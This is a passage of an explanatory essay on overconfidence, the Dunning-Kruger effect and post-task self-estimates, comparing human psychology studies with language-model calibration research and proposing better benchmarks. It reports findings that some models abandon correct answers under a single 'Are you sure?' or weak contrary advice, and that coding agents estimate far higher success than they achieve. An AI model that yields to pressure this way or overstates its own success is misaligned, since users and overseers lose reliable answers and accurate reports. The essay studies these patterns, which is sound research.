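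This is good evidence that students who learn how to solve a problem can then recognize their earlier mistakes, but weaker evidence about what separates weak from strong students in general. The bottom quarter got almost nothing right, so the number of answers they marked accurately was nearly the same as the number they admitted were wrong. An untrained student who thinks she got 6.3 right, but got none right, marks 3.7 accurately, close to the 3.5 that Kruger and Dunning observed. For these students, the measure of "metacognitive skill" therefore mostly reflects how much they overestimated their scores. It can't show whether they had poor resolution, because they had hardly any right answers to tell apart from their errors.

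### The statistical objections

Kruger and Dunning knew that imperfect tracking of the kind behind the hard-easy effect would produce some of their pattern. They argued that this regression effect should produce errors of similar size in the top and bottom quarters, but the bottom quarter's errors were nearly four times as large.

Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, argued that regression does produce unequal errors when people also tend to think they are better than average. On the logic test, the average student placed her score at the 61st percentile, 11 points too high. The bottom quarter guessed 50 points too high and the top quarter 18 points too low. If every estimate were 11 points lower, the errors would be 39 points too high and 29 points too low, which is much closer to equal. In their own replication, Krueger and Mueller found that the errors were no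 longer unequal once they statistically removed either regression or the better-than-average effect. They also tested several variables that might explain the link between low scores and overestimation, and found no evidence that any of them did.

Luck can also produce the pattern, as it can produce the hard-easy effect, because researchers use the same score to decide who is weak and who overestimated. Robert McIntosh and Sergio Della Sala call this "double dipping" in *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, an article for the British Psychological Society.

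The 45 students who took the logic test averaged 12.9 out of 20. If they had all been equally good and the questions equally hard, a rough calculation suggests that luck alone would have given the bottom quarter an average of about 10.2 and the top quarter about 15.6. The actual averages were 9.6 and 16.9, so much of the difference between weak and strong students on this test could have been luck. Luck can't explain much of the difference on the Wason test, where the bottom quarter averaged 0.3 and the top quarter all got perfect scores, but students who scored zero on it couldn't have underestimated their scores.

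Jan Magnus and Anatoly Peresetsky built this last point into a statistical model in 2022. The model includes no psychological difference between weak and strong performers, only noisy estimates on a scale with a top and a bottom, and they report that it fits their data almost perfectly. The fit shows that the pattern can arise without a metacognitive deficit, though such a deficit may still exist.

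Katherine Burson, Richard Larrick and Joshua Klayman tested the explanation in 2006 by varying the difficulty of the task. People tend to rank themselves too low on hard tasks. If everyone guesses that they are at about the 35th percentile, the bottom quarter, at the 12th, is 23 points too high and the top quarter, at the 88th, is 53 points too low, so the best performers seem to lack insight. Over 12 tasks, Burson and colleagues found that the best and worst performers judged their rank about equally accurately on moderately difficult tasks, and that the best performers were *less* accurate on harder ones. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that weak performers are always worse at judging their rank. It is less of a problem for the claim that they are worse at judging their individual answers, because percentile ranks don't measure that.

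In *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact* (2020), Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski tested for the effect without dividing people into quarters. They reasoned that if less able people judge themselves less accurately, their self-ratings should be more scattered, and the line relating self-ratings to ability should bend. They gave 929 people an intelligence test and asked them to rate their own intelligence. The scatter was about the same at all levels of ability, and the line was essentially straight. However, rating your intelligence is different from estimating your score on a test you have just taken, so these results don't rule out that less able people are worse at judging particular answers.

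Defenders of the original explanation have replied with their own experiments. *Why the Unskilled Are Unaware* (Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, 2008), co-written by Dunning and Kruger, found that poor performers still overestimated themselves in real-world settings and when they had an incentive to be accurate. This counts against the idea that they were merely boasting or not trying, but an incentive doesn't remove regression to the mean. A reply to McIntosh and Della Sala in The Psychologist argues that critics concentrate on a small part of more than 20 years of research.

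*Unskilled and optimistic* raises a different problem for the explanation. Simons studied competitive bridge players, who get regular feedback on how they compare with others. Weaker players knew their relative skill fairly well but still predicted better results than they got, so their overconfidence can't have come from not knowing that they were weak.

The best evidence that regression to the mean doesn't fully explain the pattern comes from *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence in low performers* (2021), by Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths. They modelled a person who starts with an expectation about her ability and updates it by Bayes' rule, using an imperfect sense of whether each answer was right. The model produces a Dunning-Kruger pattern even if this sense is equally good in everyone. But in large new versions of the grammar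 and logic experiments, the model fit the data better when it assumed that weak performers are worse at telling which answers are right.

Researchers keep finding the pattern in people, but regression to the mean, the better-than-average effect and the limits of the scale can produce most of it. Jansen and colleagues found some support for Kruger and Dunning's explanation of the rest, but their result leaves open whether weak performers judge their answers worse than their ability at the task would predict.

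### Five models that all state 88%

In language models, three different findings could go by the name of the Dunning-Kruger effect:

- Weak models are more overconfident than strong ones.
- A single model is more overconfident in subjects where it is weak.
- Weak models are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, even after allowing for their lower accuracy.

Suppose five models take the same test, and all of them state 88% confidence in every answer.

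| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 40% | 88% | +48 points |
| W | 55% | 88% | +33 |
| X | 70% | 88% | +18 |
| Y | 85% | 88% | +3 |
| Z | 95% | 88% | −7 |

The worst model, V, is the most overconfident, and the best, Z, is slightly underconfident. A chart of these results would look like a textbook Dunning-Kruger effect, but the pattern comes entirely from subtracting different accuracies from the same average confidence. V's confidence is no worse than Z's at identifying errors, because all five models have an area under the ROC curve of 0.50, which means their confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones at all.

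Real models have come close to this. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, a straight line through the five models' results rises by only about 0.01 points of confidence per point of accuracy. The nine models that Bentegeac and colleagues tested on medical exam questions also had similar stated confidence despite large differences in accuracy.

People's estimates can be almost as flat. Between the bottom and top quarters on Kruger and Dunning's logic test, students' scores rose by 7.3 questions while their estimated scores fell by 0.2. But on the grammar test, estimates rose by 4.0 questions while scores rose by 7.2, so people at least sometimes have a fair idea of whether they are strong or weak.

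Luck explains very little of the pattern in models, unlike in people, because Sun and colleagues asked each model thousands of questions, so a model's accuracy could hardly have been low by chance. GPT-3.5 really was far too confident, so it would be misleading to call the pattern an artefact. Its stated confidence was almost the same as that of o1, which was more than twice as accurate. But the arithmetic explains the pattern without supposing that weaker models have worse insight into their errors.

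The earliest study to look for the Dunning-Kruger effect in chatbots, *The Confidence-Competence Gap in Large Language Models* (2023), found less evidence of it than the study's reputation suggests. Singh, Devkota and colleagues asked nine models 40 questions on logic, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10 before and after answering, and also rated itself relative to other language models.

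GPT-4 got 25 questions right and 15 wrong, with high confidence every time. LLaMA-13B got at most 13 right, but its average confidence rating after answering was 7.7 out of 10, compared with 8.9 for GPT-4. This resembles the invented example, but a rating of 7.7 isn't a 77% probability, so we can't calculate an overconfidence score for either model.

After answering, Claude-2 had high confidence in 18 answers, of which 14 were right, and low confidence in 14, all of which were wrong. It was less accurate than GPT-4, but its confidence was a much better guide to which of its answers were right. Much of this may have come from its very low confidence on the law school logic questions, which would show that it recognized a kind of question it was bad at, not that it could pick out individual errors. With 40 questions per model, this is only anecdotal evidence against the idea that weaker models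 have less insight into their own accuracy.

Singh and colleagues wrote that they hadn't established a Dunning-Kruger effect. The journal version, *Do Large Language Models Show Human-like Biases?* (2024), also describes the resemblance as "not conclusively evident".

Buchanan and Maxwell, in *Do large language models Dunning-Kruger?*, compared people with BERT and similar models, an older kind that fills in missing words. Both judged how strongly pairs of words such as "lost" and "found" go together. Despite the paper's title, neither the people nor the models judged their own performance.

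### Six models and 37 programming languages

The most direct test is *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025), which reports statistically significant evidence of the effect. Its charts support a Dunning-Kruger pattern, but its statistical tables don't.

The researchers gave six models multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages, from Python to rarely used ones such as Ceylon. The models were GPT-4o, o1, a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from a DeepSeek model, Mistral, Phi-3 and Phi-4. With each answer, the models stated a confidence between 0 and 1, which the paper calls absolute confidence.

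The charts show a gap between confidence and accuracy for Mistral and Phi-3 and a much closer match for GPT-4o. Within a model, overconfidence was higher in programming languages where it did badly, such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon. This pattern was less visible within Mistral and Phi-3, which did poorly in general and were overconfident in nearly every language.

The finding about languages is the hard-easy effect, because if a model is bad at COBOL, COBOL questions are hard for it. The finding about models is what one would expect if all six models stated similar confidence. Both findings are believable and agree with other research, but neither shows that a weak model is less able to recognize its errors.

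The researchers also measured relative confidence. They showed a model two questions at a time and asked which one it was more confident of answering correctly. They used Elo, the system that ranks chess players, and TrueSkill, a similar system, to turn these choices into a score for each question. They then rescaled each set of scores so that the lowest was 0 and the highest was 1.

This ranks the questions but doesn't give a probability of being right. Even a model that answers every question correctly has a question with a score of 0, because one question has to rank last. If the scores average about 0.5 for every model, subtracting accuracy from them would make a model that gets 80% right look 30 points underconfident, and a model that gets 30% right look 20 points overconfident. The method would then produce a Dunning-Kruger pattern from any set of models, including perfectly calibrated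 ones. The paper notes that the line for relative confidence crosses the line for accuracy, and suggests that stronger models may be underconfident, but the rescaling alone could produce such a crossing.

Relative confidence could still help test whether a model has some information about its own strengths. One sign would be that the model tends to choose Python questions over COBOL questions and does better at Python. A researcher could measure this by correlating relative confidence with accuracy across languages, without subtracting one from the other.

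The paper defines overconfidence as confidence minus accuracy, but its main tables use absolute confidence minus relative confidence. This difference doesn't involve accuracy. It would be large for a model that states high confidence and has low relative scores on average.

The correlation between this difference and accuracy is +0.775. If the difference were overconfidence, a positive correlation would mean that better performers overestimate themselves more, which is the opposite of a Dunning-Kruger pattern. The paper says this at one point, but its abstract says the reverse.

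The same table reports identical results for languages and for models, down to the last digit. Both have a correlation of 0.775 and a p-value (the probability of a correlation at least this strong if there were no real relationship) of about 0.00000002. That p-value is correct for 37 languages. For six models, the same correlation would give a p-value of about 0.07, and even a perfect match between two rankings would give about 0.003. The results for models were therefore probably copied from the results for languages.

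Other results in the paper depend on the same difference between absolute and relative confidence. For example, the effect gets stronger, with a correlation of 0.921, when a model has extra training in a single programming language. It is also especially strong when the "participants" are repeated samples from the same model. These samples share one level of ability, so most of the variation in their scores should be luck. Luck alone would make the low-scoring samples look more overconfident, even with a correct measure of overconfidence.

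The paper also reports that models are more overconfident in rarer languages, but the table behind this claim correlates a language's popularity ranking with confidence alone. The table can't show overconfidence because that also depends on accuracy. The charts are better evidence.

### Whether weaker models have less insight

In several studies of models up to about mid-2025, weak models were more overconfident than strong ones. Individual models are also more overconfident in the areas where they are weak. It is still unknown whether weak models also have worse resolution than their accuracy would predict.

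As signal detection theory predicts, low ability by itself causes some loss of resolution, because an answerer uses the same evidence to choose an answer and to judge it. Kruger and Dunning made a very similar claim, that people need the same knowledge for both. This loss would occur even if every model had an M-ratio of 1, meaning that its confidence used all the evidence behind its answers. Weak models would have a separate metacognitive deficit only if their M-ratios were lower than those of strong models.

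Poor resolution alone also doesn't produce overconfidence. A model with poor resolution is overconfident only if it also has a high default confidence and fails to lower it. The invented model V has that problem, but so do W, X and Y.

The M-ratios measured by Servajean and Servajean give mixed evidence of a deficit in weaker models. DeepSeek and Mistral did much worse than GPT-5 at spotting a missing "the", and their M-ratios were also lower. But DeepSeek did as well as GPT-5 at judging whether sentences were positive or negative, and its M-ratio was no higher than on the first task. DeepSeek seems to lose about the same share of the evidence whether it is good or bad at a task.

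Mistral fits the deficit explanation better, because its M-ratio and d′ fell together across tasks. However, it barely varied its ratings on the hardest task, and three models are too few to settle the question. The medical exam study doesn't help, because it didn't correct for ability, and Cacioli's comparison covered only four small models.

A better test would start with a task that has two real alternatives and adjustable difficulty. For example, a model could read two short computer programs and decide which prints the larger number. Researchers could generate new programs that no model had seen in training, and lengthen them to make the problem harder.

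At least 20 models of widely varying ability would first answer a common set of problems, to measure how strong each one is. Each model would then answer several thousand new problems, with the problem length set so that it was right about 75% of the time, and state its confidence in each answer. Using separate problems for the two steps would prevent a model's bad luck from counting twice. Because all the models would be equally accurate in the second step, their ROC areas could be compared without correcting for accuracy.

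If weak models had areas of around 0.60 and strong models around 0.70, weak models would be worse at judging their own answers. If the areas were the same, differences in overconfidence would come from how confident the models are overall, not from how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

One weakness is that the weak models would be judging shorter programs, which might be easier or harder to assess regardless of the models' ability. Repeating the test at 65% and 85% accuracy would show whether the result depends on program length. Researchers should also record token probabilities, because a weak model might have the information and fail to state it, as Llama 3.1 did on the medical exam.

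Researchers could also repeat Kruger and Dunning's training experiment, which is easier to control with models than with people. They would take a weak model that gets about half the problems right, train one copy on solving them and another on something unrelated, and have both copies judge the original model's answers. Unlike the students in the bottom quarter of the Wason test, the model would have plenty of both right and wrong answers. If the copy trained on the problems solved new ones much better but was no better than the other copy at spotting the original model's errors, Kruger and Dunning's explanation would be wrong for that model.

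## Revising an estimate after doing the task

People tend to estimate their test scores more accurately after the test (a postdiction) than before it (a prediction), even though they haven't yet seen any marks. The usual explanation is that doing the task gives them cues about how well they did. Someone who struggled to remember a name, or hesitated between two options, can take that into account in her postdiction.

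The earlier example of Moore and Healy's model shows why this improvement isn't automatic. A quiz taker expects 5 out of 10, her true scores have a variance of 4, and her gut feeling afterwards has an error variance of 6. If she always predicts 5, her typical miss is √4, or 2 questions. If she combines her expectation with her gut feeling in the best proportions, the error variance falls to (4 × 6) / (4 + 6) = 2.4, and her typical miss to about 1.5 questions. But if she reports only her gut feeling, her typical miss is √6, or about 2.4 questions, so her postdictions are worse than her predictions.

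Noisy estimates alone can produce the hard-easy effect and much of the Dunning-Kruger pattern. Noise doesn't explain why people estimate their performance more accurately after a task than before it, so testing whether language models improve in the same way is more informative than testing them for the other two patterns.

### Five comparisons with people

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, gave people and chatbots the same tasks in five studies. The first two studies asked for estimates only after the task. In one, 502 Americans predicted the winners of American football games over ten weeks, then estimated how many of their predictions would be correct. They estimated 58.7% and got 60.6%. ChatGPT-3.5 estimated 67.1% and got 66.4%, while Google's Bard estimated 65.7% and got 56.7%. In the other, 106 people predicted the winners of nine Oscars. They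 estimated 4.29 correct and got 3.65. ChatGPT-3.5 estimated 5.83 and got 5.20, and Gemini 1.0's estimate and score both averaged 6.13.

The chatbots' confidence ratings also distinguished correct from incorrect predictions about as well as people's did, or better. For the football games, the areas under the ROC curve were 0.52 for people, 0.55 for ChatGPT and 0.60 for Bard. An early poster by Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie (2024), also titled *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty*, gave gammas of 0.05 to 0.24 for the same task, but the published paper dropped gamma after a reviewer's comments.

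The other three studies asked for both predictions and postdictions:

- **Pictionary:** 164 people guessed what 20 quick sketches showed, with 15 seconds for each.
- **Trivia:** 110 people answered 22 questions about whether a number was higher or lower than a given value, such as how many baseball players hit exactly one home run in 2024.
- **University questions:** 110 people answered 30 questions about sports teams' grades, course ratings and bookstore prices at an unnamed university. Nobody could look up the answers.

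Everyone first did a few practice items and learned the right answers, then predicted their score on the main round. During that round, they rated their confidence in each answer and got no feedback. Afterward, they estimated their score. Each chatbot did the Pictionary task 30 times and the other two tasks 100 times. The table shows the average score, the average estimate, and the average miss, which is the distance between estimate and score regardless of direction.

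| | Number right | Estimate: before / after | Average miss: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pictionary (20 sketches)** | | | |
| People | 12.38 | 13.10 / 12.87 | 2.95 / 2.36 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.50 | 13.23 / 16.07 | 1.47 / 3.67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.93 | 10.03 / 14.40 | 9.10 / 13.47 |
| **Trivia (22 questions)** | | | |
| People | 11.52 | 11.15 / 9.69 | 3.51 / 3.72 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 13.81 | 17.14 / 17.21 | 3.39 / 3.42 |
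| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.82 | 14.76 / 16.47 | 4.94 / 6.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.16 | 14.11 / 15.06 | 2.15 / 1.44 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.16 | 14.76 / 13.69 | 2.50 / 2.07 |
| **University (30 questions)** | | | |
| People | 15.45 | 17.96 / 16.72 | 4.84 / 4.28 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 16.30 | 22.69 / 22.92 | 6.39 / 6.62 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.68 | 17.75 / 20.24 | 1.57 / 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.28 | 18.94 / 20.26 | 1.08 / 1.50 |
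| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.10 | 18.04 / 17.48 | 3.98 / 3.64 |

The most striking result is from Pictionary, where Gemini predicted that it would recognize 10 of 20 sketches, recognized about one, and afterwards estimated that it had recognized more than 14. The practice round had given it five sketches with the correct answers, so it presumably had evidence that it was bad at the task before it made either estimate.

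Overall, the chatbots estimated their scores at least as accurately as people did. Across five studies, Cash and colleagues made 24 comparisons between a chatbot's average error and people's. The chatbot did better in 13, about equally well in four and worse in seven. Both Claude models' estimates were more accurate than people's, before and after the task. The chatbots did less well at revising their estimates. ChatGPT's and Gemini's estimates never became significantly more accurate after the task, and usually became less accurate. Sonnet's became more accurate for trivia but less accurate for the university questions, and only Haiku's became more accurate for both.

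### Estimates that always move in the same direction

The usual summary overstates how much people's estimates improved after they did the task. The improvement was clear for Pictionary, only marginally significant for the university questions (p = 0.07), and absent for trivia.

The direction of the changes explains nearly the whole table. People lowered their estimates in all three studies, and so did Haiku in both of its studies. ChatGPT, Gemini and Sonnet raised theirs every time. Lowering an estimate helps someone who started too high, as people did at Pictionary and on the university questions. On trivia, people's predictions were about right on average, and lowering them made people so underconfident that they estimated fewer correct answers than they would have gotten by flipping coins. Raising Sonnet's estimates made them more accurate on trivia, where they had started too low, but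 too high on the university questions, where they had started almost exactly right.

A smaller average miss can therefore come from a general habit of becoming less (or more) confident, without any knowledge of how the test went. Better evidence would be that people who did well gave higher postdictions than people who did badly. Cash and colleagues don't report this correlation, *r*, but their other figures determine it approximately:

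variance of (estimate − score) = variance of estimates + variance of scores − 2 × *r* × SD of estimates × SD of scores

For people playing Pictionary, *r* was about 0.3 before the task and a little under 0.4 after it, which suggests that they learned something about their own performance. On trivia and the university questions, *r* was zero or slightly negative both before and after. People were essentially guessing on these questions, with 52% right when chance was 50%. Their scores varied no more than coin flips would, so the only differences their postdictions could have tracked were due to luck.

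The ROC areas, which measure how well people's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones, are consistent with this. The area was 0.79 for Pictionary, but 0.50 (chance) for trivia and 0.52 for the university questions. Pictionary was therefore the only one of the three tasks that gave people a fair chance to learn from experience.

ChatGPT-4 scored nearly the same as people at Pictionary, and its confidence in individual guesses was nearly as informative, with an area under the curve of 0.76. It found the same sketches difficult, and its average confidence in each word had a correlation of 0.88 with people's. But its estimate of its total score rose by almost three sketches after the task, and the correlation between its estimates and its scores fell from about 0.3 to 0.2 or less. With 30 runs, neither correlation is strong evidence, but the rise in the estimates is too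 large to be chance.

Haiku was the exception among the chatbots, but its postdictions don't seem to reflect how well it did either. The same calculation gives correlations of about −0.2 and −0.1 between its postdictions and its scores. Its estimates became more accurate because they had been too high and it lowered them.

### Why the chatbots might not improve

Cash and colleagues suggest that chatbots lack the cues that people get from doing a task. A person identifying a sketch notices that it took her 14 seconds and that the sketch still looks like nothing in particular. A chatbot that estimates its score later has only the text of the conversation. If it answered only "owl", the text doesn't show how close it came to answering "penguin".

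The text did contain one useful cue, the model's own confidence in each answer. ChatGPT-4 could have based its postdiction on the average of its 20 ratings from the Pictionary round. If those ratings were too high overall, the postdiction would have been too high as well, even though the ratings separated right guesses from wrong ones quite well. A researcher could check this by comparing each postdiction with the average of the ratings before it.

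The studies also used the free versions of chatbots from late 2023 to March 2025. Running one chatbot 100 times is more like testing one person 100 times, with no memory of earlier attempts, than like testing 100 people. The human results therefore generalize better to other people than the chatbot results do to other language models.

People don't always become less confident after doing a task. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) describes a planning task after which people's confidence in themselves rose, most of all if they had declined an AI system's advice. So a rise in a chatbot's confidence after a task doesn't by itself show that it differs from people.

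### Holding on to an answer

Models may also give inflated postdictions because seeing their own answers makes them more confident in those answers. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, mainly using Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google.

Gemma first chose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt included advice from another language model and that model's accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. The adviser was fictitious, so the researchers could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. They either showed Gemma its first answer or replaced it with "xx". The second condition would be impossible with people, because they remember what they said.

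Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. With the answer visible and no advice, Gemma never changed it. Its confidence in that answer was also 21 percentage points higher than Bayes' rule implied, although seeing the answer gave it no new information. With the answer hidden, its confidence was almost exactly right.

Gemma also overreacted to disagreement. Suppose it is 80% confident in one latitude, and an adviser with 70% accuracy picks the other. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 63%, so it should keep its answer. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence an average of 2.58 times as far as it should have. In this example, a fall that large would take its confidence to about 37%, and it would switch. Supporting advice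 moved its confidence only 1.1 times as far as it should have. Even an adviser with 50% accuracy, which is no better than guessing on a two-option question, made Gemma switch more than half the time when its initial confidence was below about 77%.

The two effects worked against each other. If the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed its answer 85% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 39% of the time when it was visible.

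Two control experiments help explain why the visible answer mattered. When the researchers told Gemma that the answer came from another model, Gemma changed it about as often whether it was visible or hidden, which rules out a general tendency to trust whatever answer is in the prompt. In the other experiment, Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, so it wasn't simply copying what it saw.

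People show a similar *choice-supportive bias*. In a 2007 experiment, Mehrdad Jazayeri and Anthony Movshon asked people to make a two-way choice about the direction of moving dots and then estimate the exact direction. The estimates were biased towards the initial choice. Other studies have found that people come to value an option more after choosing it. Kumaran and colleagues point out that the bias in people, as in Gemma, depends on having made the choice themselves. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* adapted tasks from the human research for 19 models and also found judgments that favored the models' earlier choices.

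The overreaction to disagreement is less like human behavior. People tend to favor information that supports what they already believe, whereas Gemma gave extra weight to advice that contradicted its answer. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may make models too deferential, but they didn't test how much people would defer to the same fictitious adviser. The reaction also varies between models. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026), a single "Are you sure?" often made Claude replace its recommended price with one the user had suggested, while ChatGPT revised its recommendation more cautiously.

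A choice-supportive bias would explain why a chatbot's estimate rises once its answers are in the conversation. It would also fit Xu and colleagues' finding that an answer-free method made GPT-4o less overconfident on hard questions. But it can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o showed the bias in Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, yet its estimates in Cash and colleagues' studies rose by only 0.07 questions on trivia and 0.23 on the university questions.

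Kumaran and colleagues also measured confidence by token probabilities, which may behave differently from stated confidence. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) argues that a model's stated confidence mainly reflects how ready it is to commit to an answer, while its token probabilities follow the evidence more closely. If so, a model that has just committed to 20 answers might well state high confidence in them however hard the questions were.

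### Newer models and written reasoning

Models that write out their reasoning might have better cues, because a false start or a failed check stays in the text. *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) tested two newer models on trivia, mathematics and logic puzzles. Each model estimated its chance of solving a problem, worked through it step by step, then saw the problem and its own answer again and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The table gives the expected calibration error in percentage points (lower is better) and the area under the ROC curve (higher is better).

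| Model | Task | Calibration error: before / after | ROC area: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 19.5 / 19.4 | 0.57 / 0.61 |
| | Mathematics | 38.1 / 31.5 | 0.72 / 0.75 |
| | Logic | 48.3 / 28.6 | 0.68 / 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 7.1 / 7.7 | 0.66 / 0.70 |
| | Mathematics | 18.8 / 10.8 | 0.50 / 0.79 |
| | Logic | 34.1 / 47.2 | 0.77 / 0.70 |

These results are closer to the human pattern. The ROC area rose in five of the six rows, and Sonnet's confidence on mathematics went from useless to fairly informative. Calibration hardly changed on trivia, where an answer usually involves little written work, and improved for both models on mathematics, which involves more. This fits the idea that the written steps serve as cues. But Sonnet's calibration on logic puzzles became much worse after it reasoned through them, so written work doesn't reliably help.

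Kale asked about one problem at a time and tested no people, so this isn't a replication of the studies by Cash and colleagues. A model's later judgment of its finished solution could also improve because it checks the solution again, rather than because it remembers that the solution was hard to find. Kale told the models not to solve the problem again, but they may have done some checking anyway.

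Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found less improvement in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, which tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 software repair tasks. Before each attempt, a model read the code and estimated the chance of success. After the attempt, a fresh run of the same model reviewed the finished repair and gave a new estimate. These later estimates averaged 73% for GPT, 77% for Gemini and 61% for Claude, but the true success rates were 35%, 22% and 27%. The ROC areas fell slightly after the attempt for all three models, though the differences could be due to chance.

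The reviewer saw only the finished repair, which can look convincing even when the work behind it went badly. Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates partway through, when the model could see every step so far. Between a quarter and three-quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 17%, and GPT's fell from 67% to 47%. This resembles the human tendency to become less confident with experience, but the drop was about as large on attempts that succeeded as on attempts that failed. The prompt also told the models to look for signs of confusion, which may have encouraged doubt regardless of how the work was going.

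### A better benchmark

An experiment on this pattern has to distinguish an answerer that knows how well it did from one that habitually moves its estimates up or down. The tests would need to vary in difficulty in ways the answerer can't see in advance, so that some go much better than expected and others much worse. An answerer that learns from taking the tests should raise its estimates after those that went better and lower them after those that went worse. One that always lowers its estimates would look well calibrated after the hard tests but badly underconfident after the easy ones.

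A researcher should also give the same questions and answers to a fresh copy of the language model, without the original reasoning. If the copy estimates the scores just as well, the answers contain enough information to explain the improvement. If the original model does better only when it can see its reasoning, the record of its work is providing the cues, somewhat as the memory of hesitating does for a person. The researcher would also need people to take the same tests, and people would have to do better than chance on them, unlike on the trivia and university questions.

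## Whether models imitate human statements of confidence

People and language models share several patterns of over- and underconfidence, and it is tempting to infer that they share the cause as well. The inference runs:

- People show a pattern because of some mechanism M.
- Language models show the same pattern.
- So language models have M.

Moore and Healy propose that people show the hard-easy effect because they discount an unreliable gut feeling. GPT-4o also shows the effect, but it may do so for a different reason, since any answerer whose confidence responds too little to difficulty will show it.

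How much a match should count depends on how well the other explanations predict it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that models have M. If the hard-easy effect is 95% likely with or without M, finding it leaves her estimate at 30%. If another observation is 90% likely with M and 30% likely without it, finding it should raise her estimate to (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3), or 56%.

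The first premise is often weak too, because psychologists still disagree about what causes the patterns in people. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the same difficulty with theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe. Models match people on many tests of it, but researchers still don't agree on how people pass them. A model can also pass because it memorized the test or used superficial cues, so similar scores don't show that children and models do similar computations.

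A mismatch between language models' confidence and people's doesn't necessarily mean that different mechanisms produce them, either. Xu and colleagues found that language models' confidence responds less to difficulty than people's does, and suggest that a different mechanism produces it. But in Moore and Healy's model, responsiveness depends on how noisy the gut feeling is, so the same mechanism could produce a responsiveness of 0.88 in people and 0.2 in a language model with noisier evidence.

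Observations on which the explanations disagree are therefore more useful than matches. The table shows whether each explanation predicts them.

| Observation | Statistical | Imitation | Shared mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence grows with difficulty | Yes | Yes, if people's writing shows it | Yes |
| Stated confidence falls on round numbers | No | Yes | Not by itself |
| Confidence depends on the role a model plays, even if accuracy doesn't | No | Yes | Yes, but less after answering |
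| Confidence is lower on questions that people find hard, even if the model finds them easy | No | Yes | No |
| Human patterns survive in a model that has never read about confidence | Those that noise can produce | No | Yes |

### Round numbers

On LifeEval, the test about ages at death, Michael and colleagues found that chat models gave their confidence as a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of answers, and reasoning models did so in 61.1%. The figure would be 21% for a model that used every whole percentage equally often. People also avoid precise numbers when they state probabilities, and Michael and colleagues interpret the models' rounding as imitation of this habit.

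In the three models whose token probabilities were available, fewer than 1% of those probabilities were multiples of 5%, so the rounding happens when a model writes down its confidence. But part of the difference between written confidence and token probabilities is to be expected, because a token probability has many decimal places, such as 0.9137, and will almost never be an exact multiple of 5%.

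Rounding also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a multiple of five in only 18% of its LifeEval answers and DeepSeek-R1 in 29%, while both Claude reasoning models did so in at least 90%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 also drew on the mortality tables most often, so they were probably reporting calculated results. When they judged answers that the researchers had supplied, with nothing to calculate, at least 99% of their ratings were multiples of five. These two models seem to round mainly when they have no calculation to report.

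Rounding can't explain the size of models' errors, because it moves a number by at most 2.5 points and GPT-4o was overconfident by 50 points on the LSAT problems. A model that rounds can still adjust its confidence to the difficulty of a question. Claude Sonnet 3.7 rounded 90% of its LifeEval answers but had a small hard-easy effect, while Claude Haiku 3 rounded all of its answers and had the largest effect.

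Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that newer models also mostly give the same few numbers. They asked six models for their confidence, from 0 to 100, on exam questions, mathematics problems and questions about common misconceptions. Each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its ratings. GPT-5.2 gave 95 in 42% of cases and was right in 85% of those. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 in 68% of cases and was right in 79% of those. That is barely above its overall accuracy of 78%, which is hard to reconcile with its reported ROC area of 0.79, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

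Dai and Wang then changed the scale. On a scale from 60 to 100, someone who is 50% sure should answer 80, but the models' answers stayed clustered near the top. On irregular scales, such as 0 to 73, the models still preferred round numbers. A model that could distinguish only five levels of confidence would answer 0, 18, 37, 55 or 73 if it used the scale as intended, so a preference for numbers such as 50 and 70 suggests a habit of choosing round numbers. Dai and Wang suggest the habit may come from how often particular numbers appear in the training text. If so, models may be imitating how people write numbers in general rather than how they write about confidence.

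Dai and Wang also report that models gave more informative confidence on a scale from 0 to 20 than on the usual 0 to 100. GPT-5.2's M-ratio, for example, rose from 0.92 to 0.95. This result is less secure than the finding that models rely on a few numbers, which doesn't depend on d′. None of their tasks was a choice between two alternatives, and they computed d′ in the way that led Cacioli to withdraw his M-ratios.

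### Roles and tone

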